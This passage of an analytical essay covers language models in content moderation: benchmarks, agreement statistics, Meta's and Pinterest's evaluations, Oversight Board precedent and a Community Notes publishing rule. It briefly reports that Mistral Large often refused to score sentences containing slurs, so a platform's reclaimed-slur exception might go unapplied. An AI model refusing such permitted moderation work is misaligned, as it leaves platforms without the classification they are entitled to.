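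Discretion can be a bigger problem when the principles are looser. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who compare chatbot answers to produce training data. The researchers measured how much discretion the annotators had in deciding which answer better fitted a set of principles, judged it excessive, and found that the annotators often used it arbitrarily. The annotators were not platform reviewers and had no enforcement guidance, so the finding only shows what can happen without detailed instructions.

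I therefore think replacing human reviewers with models is more likely to change how errors are distributed than how much discretion is used. Thousands of reviewers who interpret an exception differently will make scattered mistakes, and a user who posts again may get a different result. One model tends to apply the same interpretation to every similar post. This is more consistent, but a user it treats wrongly has little chance of getting a different result by posting again.

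### One text, several models

A platform's choice of model also affects verdicts, and this was true before policy-as-prompt. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned classifiers for toxic language, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting point of training. The versions were about equally accurate on average, but the verdict on roughly 30% of texts could change with the seed, including some texts on which human annotators had agreed unanimously.

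Gomez and colleagues compare moderation that depends on a random seed to a judge who flips coins. Under the human rights treaty that the Oversight Board applies, a restriction on speech must be based on a rule, and a random seed is not a rule. Their classifiers were not given a written policy, so the 30% figure does not apply to prompted models. A platform that prompts an existing model doesn't draw a new seed, but its decisions still depend on the result of the developer's training.

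*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, built by combining the names of 125 groups with stock hateful, neutral and positive phrases. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.94 and OpenAI's gave 0.42. The gap was wider for friendly sentences that contained slurs against Black people, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.86 and 1.00 and OpenAI's service scored between 0.02 and 0.14.

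Some of those scores are confidence levels and others are ratings, so part of the gap may come from the scales. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left out a definition of hate speech because they were measuring what each system treats as hateful by default. Their results are relevant to a prompt like the one in the tutorial, but they cannot show how far models differ when given the same policy.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gave five open models the same 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. On 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that a response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85%. Such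 rules are closer in detail to Facebook's 50 words of 2011 than to its present policy, so a detailed moderation policy should produce less disagreement.

Two models applying the same written policy can still disagree about which posts violate it. The precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report imply that, with Bluesky's full policy, GPT-5.6 flagged about 50 of 1,000 random posts and Gemini 3.5 about 33. The human annotators flagged 27. Both models caught a similar number of the violations the annotators identified, so most of the difference between the models was in posts the annotators considered acceptable. On a platform with a billion posts, a gap of 17 in 1,000 would come to 17 million posts.

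### Narrowing the room for interpretation

He et al. borrowed two remedies from law. Courts limit their own discretion by adopting stated methods of interpretation, and legislatures and agencies rewrite laws that people keep reading differently.

To measure disagreement, they used entropy. If p is the share of judges who find that a response complies with a rule, then the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

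The entropy of the judges' verdicts is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The first remedy was to tell all five models to use the same approach, chosen from twelve. The approaches included reading a rule narrowly, by its words, and reading it broadly, by its purpose. When given no approach, the models leaned towards broad readings on average. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, giving no approach produced the highest or nearly the highest entropy, though some approaches helped with one rule and not with another.

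A platform could put such an instruction in its moderation prompt, but it would have to decide which reading it wants, just as the ads site would have to decide what it means by "payment".

The second remedy was to reword the rules. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under all twelve approaches to find the wording that produced the least disagreement. Small edits had large effects, as these three examples show.

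| Original rule for a response | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Must "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| Must "respect" privacy, family and property rights | 0.345 | Must "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| Must "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | Must "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

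The first row shows how the revision produces agreement. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the original rule, but nobody could say that it condones torture, which the revised rule forbids. The revision replaces a duty to speak against something with a duty not to support it, though most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning.

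Greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. For a moderation policy, someone who knows that intention would have to approve each rewrite. This would also return to the policy writers some of the power that Keydar and colleagues fear has moved to the model, because the writers would make the choice in advance.

### One instruction among several

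Neumann and colleagues object to relying on a prompt at all, however clearly it is worded. A moderation prompt is usually one layer in what they call a "prompt stack". The company that developed the model sets the highest layer, businesses that build on it come next, and users come last. A model should follow a lower instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. What a platform intends as hard rules is therefore one instruction in a hierarchy that others control and that the platform may not be able to see. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot guarantee how the model will behave.

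Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, which they took as a sign of built-in safeguards. A platform could therefore write an excellent exception for reclaimed slurs and still find that the model would not apply it. Running an open model on its own servers would let the platform avoid another company's prompts, but the model would still behave as it was trained to.

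One reply is that platforms have never had guarantees from human reviewers either and have managed by checking their work, which they can also do with a model. Suppose a platform draws 3,000 posts at random, has experts check the model's verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the platform can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This calculation doesn't require knowing what is in the prompt stack.

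Neumann and colleagues want evaluations of this sort, including tests of how sensitive the model is to changes in the prompts, but they say that testing doesn't guarantee good governance. They are right that a low error rate does not give users a way to contest a decision. The bound covers only the model and prompts that the platform tested, so an unannounced update by the developer can invalidate it. It also doesn't cover posts written specifically to fool the model. And a bound for random posts is almost no evidence of how the model handles reclaimed slurs, because a sample of 3,000 posts might not contain any.

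## Measuring agreement with expert moderators

A platform that has experts check a model's verdicts assumes that the experts are right. Researchers call the labels they count as correct "ground truth". In moderation, these labels are always somebody's judgment, so a model's score depends on whose judgment is used.

### Whose judgment counts

The cheapest ground truth is one reviewer's decision. Taking the majority of three reviewers costs three times as much but removes some individual mistakes. A golden set relies on fewer people with more training. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform ranks its sources of decisions. Policy experts write the policy and make the final decisions about its meaning. Highly trained specialists label the golden set. Experienced reviewers, called leads, supervise the ordinary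 reviewers. Pinterest ranks ordinary reviewers and language models together at the bottom because both are cheap to use in large numbers and less reliable.

Pinterest uses a small model, rather than random sampling, to pick posts for its golden set that differ from those already there, so that the specialists spend their time on new kinds of content. When the policy changes, they relabel the whole set under the new version, so a verdict on the same post can go from correct to incorrect.

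A golden set measures how well a model follows the platform's own reading of its policy. If the policy experts read a rule more broadly than users would, as happened with Meta's criteria for hate symbols, a model that reads it just as broadly gets full marks. An appellate ruling can reject the platform's reading. But the Oversight Board's members did not write the policy and also apply human rights norms, so a model can disagree with them while applying the text exactly as the platform intended. Scoring against the Board's verdict alone also ignores how close the vote was, so if a panel splits three to two, a model that sides with the two dissenters is marked wrong.

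Academic researchers often have to supply the expert judgments themselves, as Majumdar and colleagues did when they labelled their Bluesky test set. It included 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, and they judged only 83.7% of these to be violations. Either Bluesky or the researchers misjudged the other 163. On these 1,000 posts, a model that reproduced Bluesky's labels would score 100% if graded against those labels, but 83.7% if graded against the researchers' labels.

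### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose experts and a model each judge the same 1,000 posts. The experts flag 50 and the model flags 50, with 30 posts flagged by both.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Experts flag | 30 | 20 |
| Experts do not flag | 20 | 930 |

The model and the experts agree on 960 of 1,000 posts, or 96%. But the model's precision is only 60% (the experts also flagged 30 of the 50 posts it flagged), and its recall is also 60% (it caught 30 of the 50 posts the experts flagged). Most of the agreement comes from harmless posts that almost no system would flag.

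Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance would produce. Suppose the model still flagged 5% of posts but picked them at random. It and the experts would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of posts, and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is the sum, 90.5%. In general, if the experts flag a share *a* of posts and the model flags a share *b*, chance agreement is

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

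Only 9.5 percentage points remain between chance and perfect agreement, and the model has gained 5.5 of them. Kappa is the share it has gained. Writing p_o for the observed agreement,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

In published results on the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, which implies that it agreed with the researchers on almost 98% of posts. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.59.

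F1 can mislead too, especially when violations are common. On the posts Bluesky had already moderated, the four leading models in the test each scored an F1 of 0.92. But a system that flagged all of those posts would have scored 0.91, so the result is weak evidence that the models can distinguish violations from acceptable posts. On random posts, where flagging everything would perform very badly, the same four models scored between 0.41 and 0.60.

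### The ceiling set by human error

Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes/no question correctly 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of posts. Both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of posts, and they agree on these too, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Altogether they agree on 74.5% of posts.

A model that agrees with a reviewer on 75% of posts may therefore be about as good as a second reviewer. Even a flawless model would agree with either reviewer only 85% of the time. A model that had learned one reviewer's habits, including their mistakes, could agree with that reviewer more often than the flawless model would.

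The kappa between these two reviewers depends heavily on how common violations are in the posts they see. It is 0.49 if half the posts are violations and 0.15 if 5% are, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in both cases. Comparing kappas from two test sets makes little sense unless violations are about equally common in both.

With three such reviewers, a majority vote would be right 93.9% of the time. Real reviewers gain less from voting because they tend to misjudge the same posts. Pinterest's results suggest this, although it publishes only the differences from a single reviewer's scores. In a test on adult content, one model's recall was 22.6 points above the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's recall was at most 77.4%. If three reviewers with a recall of 77% missed violations independently, a majority vote would raise recall by almost 10 points, but in Tian and colleagues'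 test it rose by 4.0 points.

Reviewers who make the same mistakes also look better than they are if they are only compared with each other. Pinterest therefore measures both agreement among labellers and agreement with the golden set. If labellers agree with each other but not with the golden set, they probably share a misunderstanding of the policy and need retraining on that point. If they disagree with each other, the policy may be unclear or the training poor.

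This arithmetic also assumes that every post has one right answer. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) use Reddit's records to argue that the rules can often support either decision.

### Results with the policy alone

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023), the first large test on Reddit, is now mainly of historical interest. It gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic-based communities, and tested the model on 500 comments from each that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. In the median subreddit, accuracy was 63.7%, precision 83% and recall 39.8%. A version of GPT-3.5 released three months earlier had a median recall of 63% with the same prompts and comments.

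In many newer tests, as in this design, about half the items are violations, which inflates precision. If a model kept the same error rates on a stream where only 5% of comments broke the rules, its precision would fall from 83% to about 20%, because it would have many more acceptable comments to flag by mistake.

#### PluRule

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The researchers began with public comments in which Reddit moderators told users which rule they had broken. They paired each offending comment with another from the same discussion that no moderator had acted on. The model is given the community's rules and one of the two comments, and must pick the broken rule from a list or answer "no rules broken". The benchmark has 13,371 pairs from 1,989 communities. Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%.

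GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when given only the comment, the rules and a description of the community. Its best score was 57.7%, when it was also given the discussion, the original post and which user wrote what. Kachwala and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than the trivial answer.

That comparison somewhat understates the model's performance. Always answering "no rules broken" would catch no violations, whereas GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43.3% of the violating comments and cleared 72.1% of the others. If violating comments count double, GPT-5.2 scores 52.9%, compared with 33.3% for always answering "no rules broken". Still, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the acceptable comments, so a moderator could hardly rely on it.

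The scoring is also strict, because a model that chooses a different rule from the moderator is marked wrong. In a discussion about a hotel in Santa Monica, one user wrote that another "must work for Dell" and called Dell "a right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, which would have led to the same action. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured the effect of this scoring on Jev, the commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. In PluRule's six largest communities, given only the rules, Jev was right 64.4% of the time about whether a comment broke any rule, but only 52.7% of the time when it also had to name the rule.

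PluRule's ground truth is weaker for the acceptable comments than for the violations, because comments were treated as acceptable if no moderator acted on them, and perhaps no moderator read them. The researchers also matched comments from before March 2023 to the rules each community had in November 2025, so a few comments may be labeled as violations of rules that were worded differently when the comments were posted. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the moderators' comments and found that the benchmark had recorded the rule the moderator cited in 96 of them. This check doesn't show whether the moderators' decisions were correct.

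GPT-5.2 did best on rules that most communities have, such as civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%). It scored lower on rules about low-effort posts (43%) and relevance (44%). Communities differ on what counts as low effort, and their written rules seldom explain it. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models may be applying general standards from their training. Volunteers who have moderated a community for years know its habits, which the prompt doesn't include.

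On the full test set, Jev scored 48.4% with the rules alone and 52.0% with a fuller prompt. The stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.2 may do better, but no model can reliably infer local habits that are missing from its input.

#### HateModerate

In *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a test from the 41 guidelines in Facebook's hate speech policy as of November 2022. They recruited 28 computer science graduate students. Seven of them searched existing datasets for sentences that matched each guideline, and used GPT-3 to write more where they found too few. Several used Google or ChatGPT to work out what a guideline meant.

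Others from the group of 28 then checked the matches, and their agreement shows why correcting for chance matters. They agreed 89.6% of the time on the hateful examples and 91.2% on the others. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but allows any number of labellers, was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the others. Presumably the checkers accepted most of the hateful examples, so they would often have agreed by chance.

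Zheng and colleagues deleted every example that even one checker rejected. This made the labels cleaner but removed many of the borderline cases a moderator would want to test a model on. A high score on HateModerate therefore shows that a model follows the 2022 policy, as graduate students understood it, on fairly clear examples.

The original study tested four classifiers that did not read the policy. OpenAI's classifier conformed to the policy best, and all four handled severe violations, such as violent speech, better than stereotyping. Mazzoni and Failla later gave the policy to Jev and to Laya, an open-source model of the same kind. In their version of the test, 59.3% of the 3,302 sentences violated the policy.

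In 71.2% of cases, Jev correctly decided whether a sentence broke the policy. It caught 98.2% of the violations but also flagged about two-thirds of the permitted sentences, many of which Zheng and colleagues had chosen because they resembled hateful ones. When it also had to name the guideline, its score fell to 29.4%, though adding past decisions to the prompt raised this considerably. Laya flagged every sentence, which gave it perfect recall and an accuracy of 59.3% without requiring any understanding of the policy.

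#### Models against reviewers

Neither benchmark had ordinary reviewers judge the same items, so we can't tell from them whether a person would do better. Pinterest made that comparison, using specialists' labels as the ground truth. In Tian and colleagues' test on adult content, GPT-5 with one prompt beat a single reviewer by 0.9 points on accuracy and 3.1 on F1. The share of violations it caught was 13.5 points higher, but the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flagged was also 16.5 points higher.

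Whether GPT-5 does better than human moderators depends on how common violations are. If 50 of 1,000 posts were violations, these differences would mean that GPT-5 caught about 7 more violations but flagged about 157 more acceptable posts. The real number of extra mistakes would probably be lower, since a golden set contains unusually difficult posts, but GPT-5 would be unlikely to keep its lead on accuracy.

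In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in two policy areas, which Pinterest does not name. The table gives percentage-point differences from one trained reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a labeller flags, so a negative difference in this rate is an improvement.

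| Labeller | F1, area A | False positive rate, area A | F1, area B | False positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | −1.9 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model runs | −1.8 | −2.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher F1 than one reviewer in both areas but made more false positives. Three reviewers voting together had the highest F1 in both areas and made fewer false positives than one reviewer. So a good model with a carefully tested prompt can roughly match one trained reviewer, at least on these policies. Pinterest uses the models' labels to estimate how much violating content people see, not to remove posts.

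### Meta's comparisons with its own reviewers

In May 2025, Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. The following March, Meta (2026) reported that in early tests its new AI systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. In November, the company told the Guardian that in its latest tests the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

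The March figure covers one kind of content, and the November figure is an average over kinds that Meta did not list, so the drop from 60% to 13% doesn't mean that the systems got worse.

Meta has not defined a mistake in either case, and the definition matters. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 posts are violations, and the moderators remove 60 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and miss ten violations. A system that finds 10% more violations would find 44 instead of 40 and miss six. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, a 13% cut takes them from 20 to about 17. If it also includes missed violations, the total falls from 30 to about 26. Six of those are missed violations, which leaves 20 wrongful removals, the same number as before. In that case, Meta's figures could be accurate without users being any less likely to lose an acceptable post.

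Meta also hasn't disclosed who decides that a verdict was a mistake. If a second reviewer decides, and is right 85% of the time, even a flawless system will appear wrong on 15% of posts. Policy experts would be a better choice, but the test would then measure agreement with Meta's own reading of its rules. Counting successful appeals would miss mistakes that nobody appealed. Meta says experts will evaluate the systems, but it doesn't explain how they labelled the posts in these tests or whether they knew which verdicts came from a machine.

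The human baseline is just as vague. Pinterest's results show that beating one contractor's first decision is much easier than beating a majority of three. Meta has also not said how many posts it tested, how it chose them, or how the results varied by language. An average could hide serious problems in some languages, and Meta employees say the systems do struggle in some. It could also hide short failures. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period", while its rate of mistakes was otherwise steady over the quarter.

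Some secrecy is reasonable, since exact error rates could help people evade enforcement. Pinterest withholds its absolute figures too, but it names the models, defines each measure and says who labelled the posts. Meta could do the same without revealing much.

Outside checks may soon become harder, because Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. Small errors can badly distort that measurement. As Dobi and colleagues point out, if 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of all other views, about half of the violations it counts will be false. A change in the published prevalence may also result from a change in labelling, as Meta said happened with nudity on Instagram. Readers could tell only if Meta had people and the model label the same sample and published the difference.

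## What makes a past decision a precedent

Besides its written policy, a platform has a record of its past decisions. Suppose the ads site once left up an ad asking £40 for a cat because the user had posted vet's receipts covering that amount. The site could use that decision in several ways, most of which would not make it a precedent.

The site could use the ad as a training example for a classifier. The ad would shift the classifier's parameters slightly, along with thousands of other examples, and nobody could later cite it as the reason for a verdict or argue that it did not apply. The site could also count the ad in a statistic. If reviewers have removed 90% of ads that ask for a fee, they will probably remove the next one too, but that is only a prediction. Reviewers who had been misreading the policy would produce the same figure. Or the site could print the ad in its policy as an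 illustration. An illustration guides whoever applies the rule, but its authority comes from the policy's writers, who can invent the example and leave out awkward details.

A precedent is a decision about an actual case that later deciders must either follow or distinguish. To distinguish it, they must point to a difference that justifies another result. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines a court that let an airline refuse a passenger's pet crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though the passenger kept it on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then wants to bring an assistance dog, which also poses some risk. The court cannot rule for this passenger just because the dog is on a leash, since it already rejected that argument in the crocodile case. It can rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance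 animal, which the crocodile was not.

### The Oversight Board's line on threats

Under its charter, the Oversight Board should treat an earlier decision as "highly persuasive" when "the facts, applicable policies, or other factors are substantially similar". This is weaker than a binding rule because a panel can still depart from the earlier decision for good enough reasons. The charter does not define "substantially similar". Under the Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), staff note which earlier decisions set a precedent for each shortlisted case.

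In *Iran protest slogan* (2023), the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a post containing "marg bar Khamenei" because it read the phrase as political rhetoric.

The Oversight Board later considered an Instagram video of a man confronting a woman in the street for not wearing the hijab. Meta had removed it because of a line in the caption, "it is not far to make you into pieces". Linguists who advised the Board thought the line expressed anger and resentment towards the regime. The Board concluded that the post was more likely to provoke violence by the regime than against it, and again overturned the removal. It cited the slogan case, where it had already criticised Meta's guidance. Meta allowed for language and context in its published policy, but in its internal guidance it told reviewers to remove any post that had both a threat and a target.

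The slogan and the caption have no words in common, but the Board read the violent language in both as an expression of anger at a government. The panel could have distinguished the slogan case by arguing that "marg bar" is a stock phrase that Iranians know not to take literally, while the caption was the user's own sentence, but it reached the same result.

The Oversight Board sometimes reaches different outcomes in cases on similar subjects. In *Ayahuasca brew* (2022), it overturned the removal of an Instagram post discussing a plant-based brew with religious uses. In another case, it ordered Meta to remove a post promoting ketamine for treatments that US regulators had not approved. These outcomes are compatible if it matters that the ketamine post was a paid partnership, or that the ayahuasca post concerned a religious practice. A later panel cannot tell from the outcomes alone which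 difference counted, so it has to read the Board's reasons.

### How a ruling reaches other posts

The charter's rule on precedent applies to the Board itself. Meta's reviewers apply Meta's policy and enforcement guidance, so a ruling affects their work only if Meta passes it on.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling. It must also extend the ruling to "identical content with parallel context" still on its platforms, but only if it judges that it has the capacity. Software can find identical content, as Meta's banks of images and videos already do, but parallel context is harder to identify. If someone reposted the video from Iran to praise the man in it, for example, the context would not be parallel.

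This duty had little effect on the treatment of the protest slogan. According to Gizmodo, the Board was concerned that Meta had not acted "at scale" to allow the slogan during the protests, even though Meta had accepted that it posed no risk of harm in that case. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* records that the Board recommended new guidance for reviewers on the slogan. Meta's wider change therefore followed a recommendation it was free to decline.

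In *Meta's Oversight Board*, Wong and Floridi (2022) consider Meta's control over precedent one of the Board's main weaknesses. They quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's warning that if precedent required cases to be identical in every respect, "nothing would be a precedent for anything else". Meta itself interprets the test for extending a ruling to other posts, so it could avoid extending one by citing a trivial difference or exaggerating how hard the ruling would be to apply. When Wong and Floridi wrote, Meta had not disclosed how often it extended rulings.

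They also point out a bias towards removal. The duty covers only content still on the platforms, so it can extend an order to remove a post to other posts, but not an order to restore one. In 2021, for example, the Oversight Board ruled against the removal of a breast cancer awareness post, yet in 2025 it issued a single decision on fifteen appeals from users whose breast cancer posts Meta had removed. The posts were of different types, so a test that requires identical content would not have covered them even if it had applied to removed posts. The appeals show that the 2021 ruling had not settled the matter in practice, though they don't establish an error rate.

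Wong and Floridi propose four reforms:

1. The Board, not Meta, should decide when a precedent applies.
2. Precedents should apply to decisions that users are currently appealing, which would include removals.
3. The terms "identical content with parallel context" and "technically and operationally feasible" need clear definitions.
4. New appellate boards of ordinary users, chosen at random from the relevant region and paid a little, should decide whether an earlier ruling covers a new case. If none does, Meta's decision would stand unless the Board took the case itself.

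The argument for giving the Board control is strong, because Meta is a party to every dispute in which it now interprets the test. The user boards are a riskier idea. Deciding whether two cases are alike is often just as hard as deciding a case from scratch, and the idea depends on it being simpler.

*The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* argues that much of the scepticism about the Board comes from comparing it with domestic courts, when international human rights tribunals are a better comparison. On that view, people should not expect the Board to control Meta's reviewers as a supreme court controls lower courts. Users would still need a way to find out whether Meta had applied a ruling on one post to others.

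### Ranking reasons

Mullins sets out the philosopher John Horty's precise account of what following a precedent requires. In this account, factors are facts that favour one side or the other. A case consists of a set of factors X, an outcome s and a reason R, which is the set of factors the court relied on. All the factors in R must favour the winning side.

The decision ranks that reason above everything on the losing side, because the losing factors were all present and did not prevail. If X₋ is the set of losing factors in the case, and U and V are sets of factors favouring the losing and winning sides, then

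U < V whenever U ⊆ X₋ and R ⊆ V.

In Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, courts build up a shared ranking of reasons case by case, instead of making and modifying rules. A new decision is permissible if adding it to the record does not leave two reasons each ranked above the other.

Suppose the ads site's policy still allows rehoming only "without payment", which doesn't specify whether vet fees count as payment. In the £40 case, the fee favoured removal. Two factors favoured keeping the ad: the receipts covered the fee, and the user was moving to a flat that did not allow pets. The site kept the ad up and gave the receipts as its reason. It therefore ranked the receipts above the fee, or {fee} < {receipts}.

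| New ad | Factors for removal | Factors for keeping | Effect of the £40 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog for £55, with receipts for £55 | Fee | Receipts | The site must keep the ad |
| Three kittens at £60 each "to cover vaccinations", no receipts | Fee | User's claim about costs | None |
| The same kittens with receipts, from a user who has advertised four litters this year | Fee, repeated litters | Receipts | The site must keep the ad or distinguish the ruling |

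The site cannot use the fee as a reason to remove the dog ad, because that would rank the fee above the receipts. The facts that the animal is a dog and that the fee is £15 higher matter only if the site treats them as factors.

In the £40 ruling, the site decided that receipts were enough to keep an ad up. The kitten post has no receipts, so that reason doesn't apply to it. The site can keep the post or remove it, because it did not decide that every ad needs receipts.

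If the kitten post does have receipts, but the user keeps advertising litters, the site can remove the post and distinguish the £40 ruling by citing the litters, a factor the earlier case lacked. Repeated litters then outweigh receipts, which outweigh the fee, and this ranking is consistent. The removal becomes a precedent too. If an animal shelter that regularly advertises litters later posts a similar ad, the site can keep it up by citing the user's charitable status, but not by citing the receipts alone.

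Horty also describes a rival account, the result model, which is based only on the facts and not on the stated reason. Under this model, the site would have to keep a new ad only if it had every factor that favoured keeping the £40 ad and no new factor against it. The dog's owner is not moving house, so the site could remove that ad. A platform that stores only posts and verdicts, without reasons, can get only this weaker constraint from its record.

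### Which similarities matter

Horty's account starts from a given list of factors. On a real platform, someone has to decide that receipts, but not the colour of the kittens, belong on that list.

Wording is a poor guide to whether a past decision applies. Two users could post the kitten ad word for word, ending with "receipts attached", but one might attach a bill for £60 per kitten and the other a bill for £6. Software that looked for similar text would match these two ads, though the £40 ruling covers only the first. It might also miss the dog ad, which the ruling does cover.

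Wong and Floridi analyse a case from Ethiopia with the same structure. In July 2021, a Facebook user accused Tigrayan forces and civilians of killing, rape and looting. Meta removed the post as hate speech, then decided this was a mistake and restored it. The Board ordered Meta to remove it again, this time because it was an unverifiable rumour that could contribute to imminent violence. Wong and Floridi infer that the Board would probably have left up a similar post if the author had supplied evidence. A model given only the text and the outcome could not determine that the missing evidence had decided the case.

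Precedents also do little to constrain later decisions if almost any difference between cases is enough to avoid following them. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* considers a system with 26 factors, each present or absent, which allows 2²⁶ (about 67 million) different cases. Under the result model, it is "all too easy" to find a factor that distinguishes a new case from an old one, and relying on stated reasons only partly solves the problem. The paper proposes applying precedents to separate issues instead of whole cases. An issue with two relevant factors has only four possible combinations, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue in the system.

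The ads site could do the same with its yes/no questions. The £40 ruling would then be a precedent on whether a fee counts as payment, and the user's litters would fall under a separate question about commercial breeding. The ruling would be harder to dismiss over an unrelated difference, but the site would still have to choose the right questions.

A decider can also escape a precedent by reinterpreting it. Someone who disliked the £40 ruling might claim that it applied only to people who had to give up a pet because they were moving. The move was among the facts, but the site had not relied on it. Mullins shows that if courts could do this without limit, Horty's account would reduce to the result model, because the reasons courts gave would no longer constrain anyone. Mullins prefers to treat the practice as a limited form of overruling, which needs a separate justification.

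This matters for platforms that use language models, because a model can write a plausible distinction between almost any two posts. A platform could require the model to name the factor it relies on, then check that the factor is present in the new post and absent from the old one. This check would reject the claim about moving house, since the new post has no extra factor, but it would not show whether a factor that passed deserved any weight.

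Past decisions can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one court rules for the plaintiff and another rules for the defendant on facts that were more favourable to the plaintiff. Under the result model, both precedents can then apply to a third case and require opposite outcomes. Courts usually resolve such conflicts by following the higher court or the more recent decision. A platform with thousands of reviewers will have many contradictory decisions on record, so it needs similar rules before it can treat that record as precedent.

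### Publishing Community Notes by precedent

A system can avoid the problem of relevant similarity by fixing in advance exactly what counts. Laprevotte (2026) does this in *Needs More Ratings* for Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that people with different political outlooks find helpful. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

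X's main scoring method adjusts each rating for the rater's usual generosity and viewpoint. It then pulls a note's score towards zero, roughly as if nine more people had rated the note and found it unhelpful. If a note has k ratings with an adjusted average of r, X requires

r × k / (k + 8.97) ≥ 0.40.

A note with an average of 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36, but many good notes never get that many.

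Laprevotte's rule compares a note with the notes that X has already published. It divides raters into two camps by their rating history and takes four measurements for each: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number from the far end of that camp. A note is at least as strong as another if it is no worse on any of the eight measurements. The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

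1. It is at least as strong as five or more published notes.
2. No note that X rated unhelpful is at least as strong as it is.
3. Its total support reaches a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the other conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either camp.

This closely resembles the result model, except that it requires five precedents instead of one. Laprevotte calls the precedents "evidential rather than topical". A published note about vaccines can support a new note about football, because the rule compares only how people rated the notes, although the raters themselves still judge the content. Nobody can distinguish a precedent by pointing to a ninth measurement, even a relevant one.

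Notes published under the rule cannot gradually lower its standard, either. If a note is published because it is at least as strong as five precedents, any later note that matches it also matches those five, and so would have qualified without it. The standard could fall if X published notes on weaker evidence by some other method and added them to the record.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using older notes as precedents. The rule published 105,019 notes, while X published 91,670. The rule's notes included 75.4% of those X published and 35,945 that X did not. When both published a note, the rule published it first 68.7% of the time, with a median lead of 0.9 hours.

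To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had shown notes to at random. They rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, close to the 86.5% for notes that only X published but below the 90.8% for all of X's published notes. About a third of the notes the rule added early no longer met its conditions when X finalised their status, up to two weeks after they were written. X could recheck notes and withdraw those. A replay also cannot show how publishing a note sooner would have changed its later ratings.

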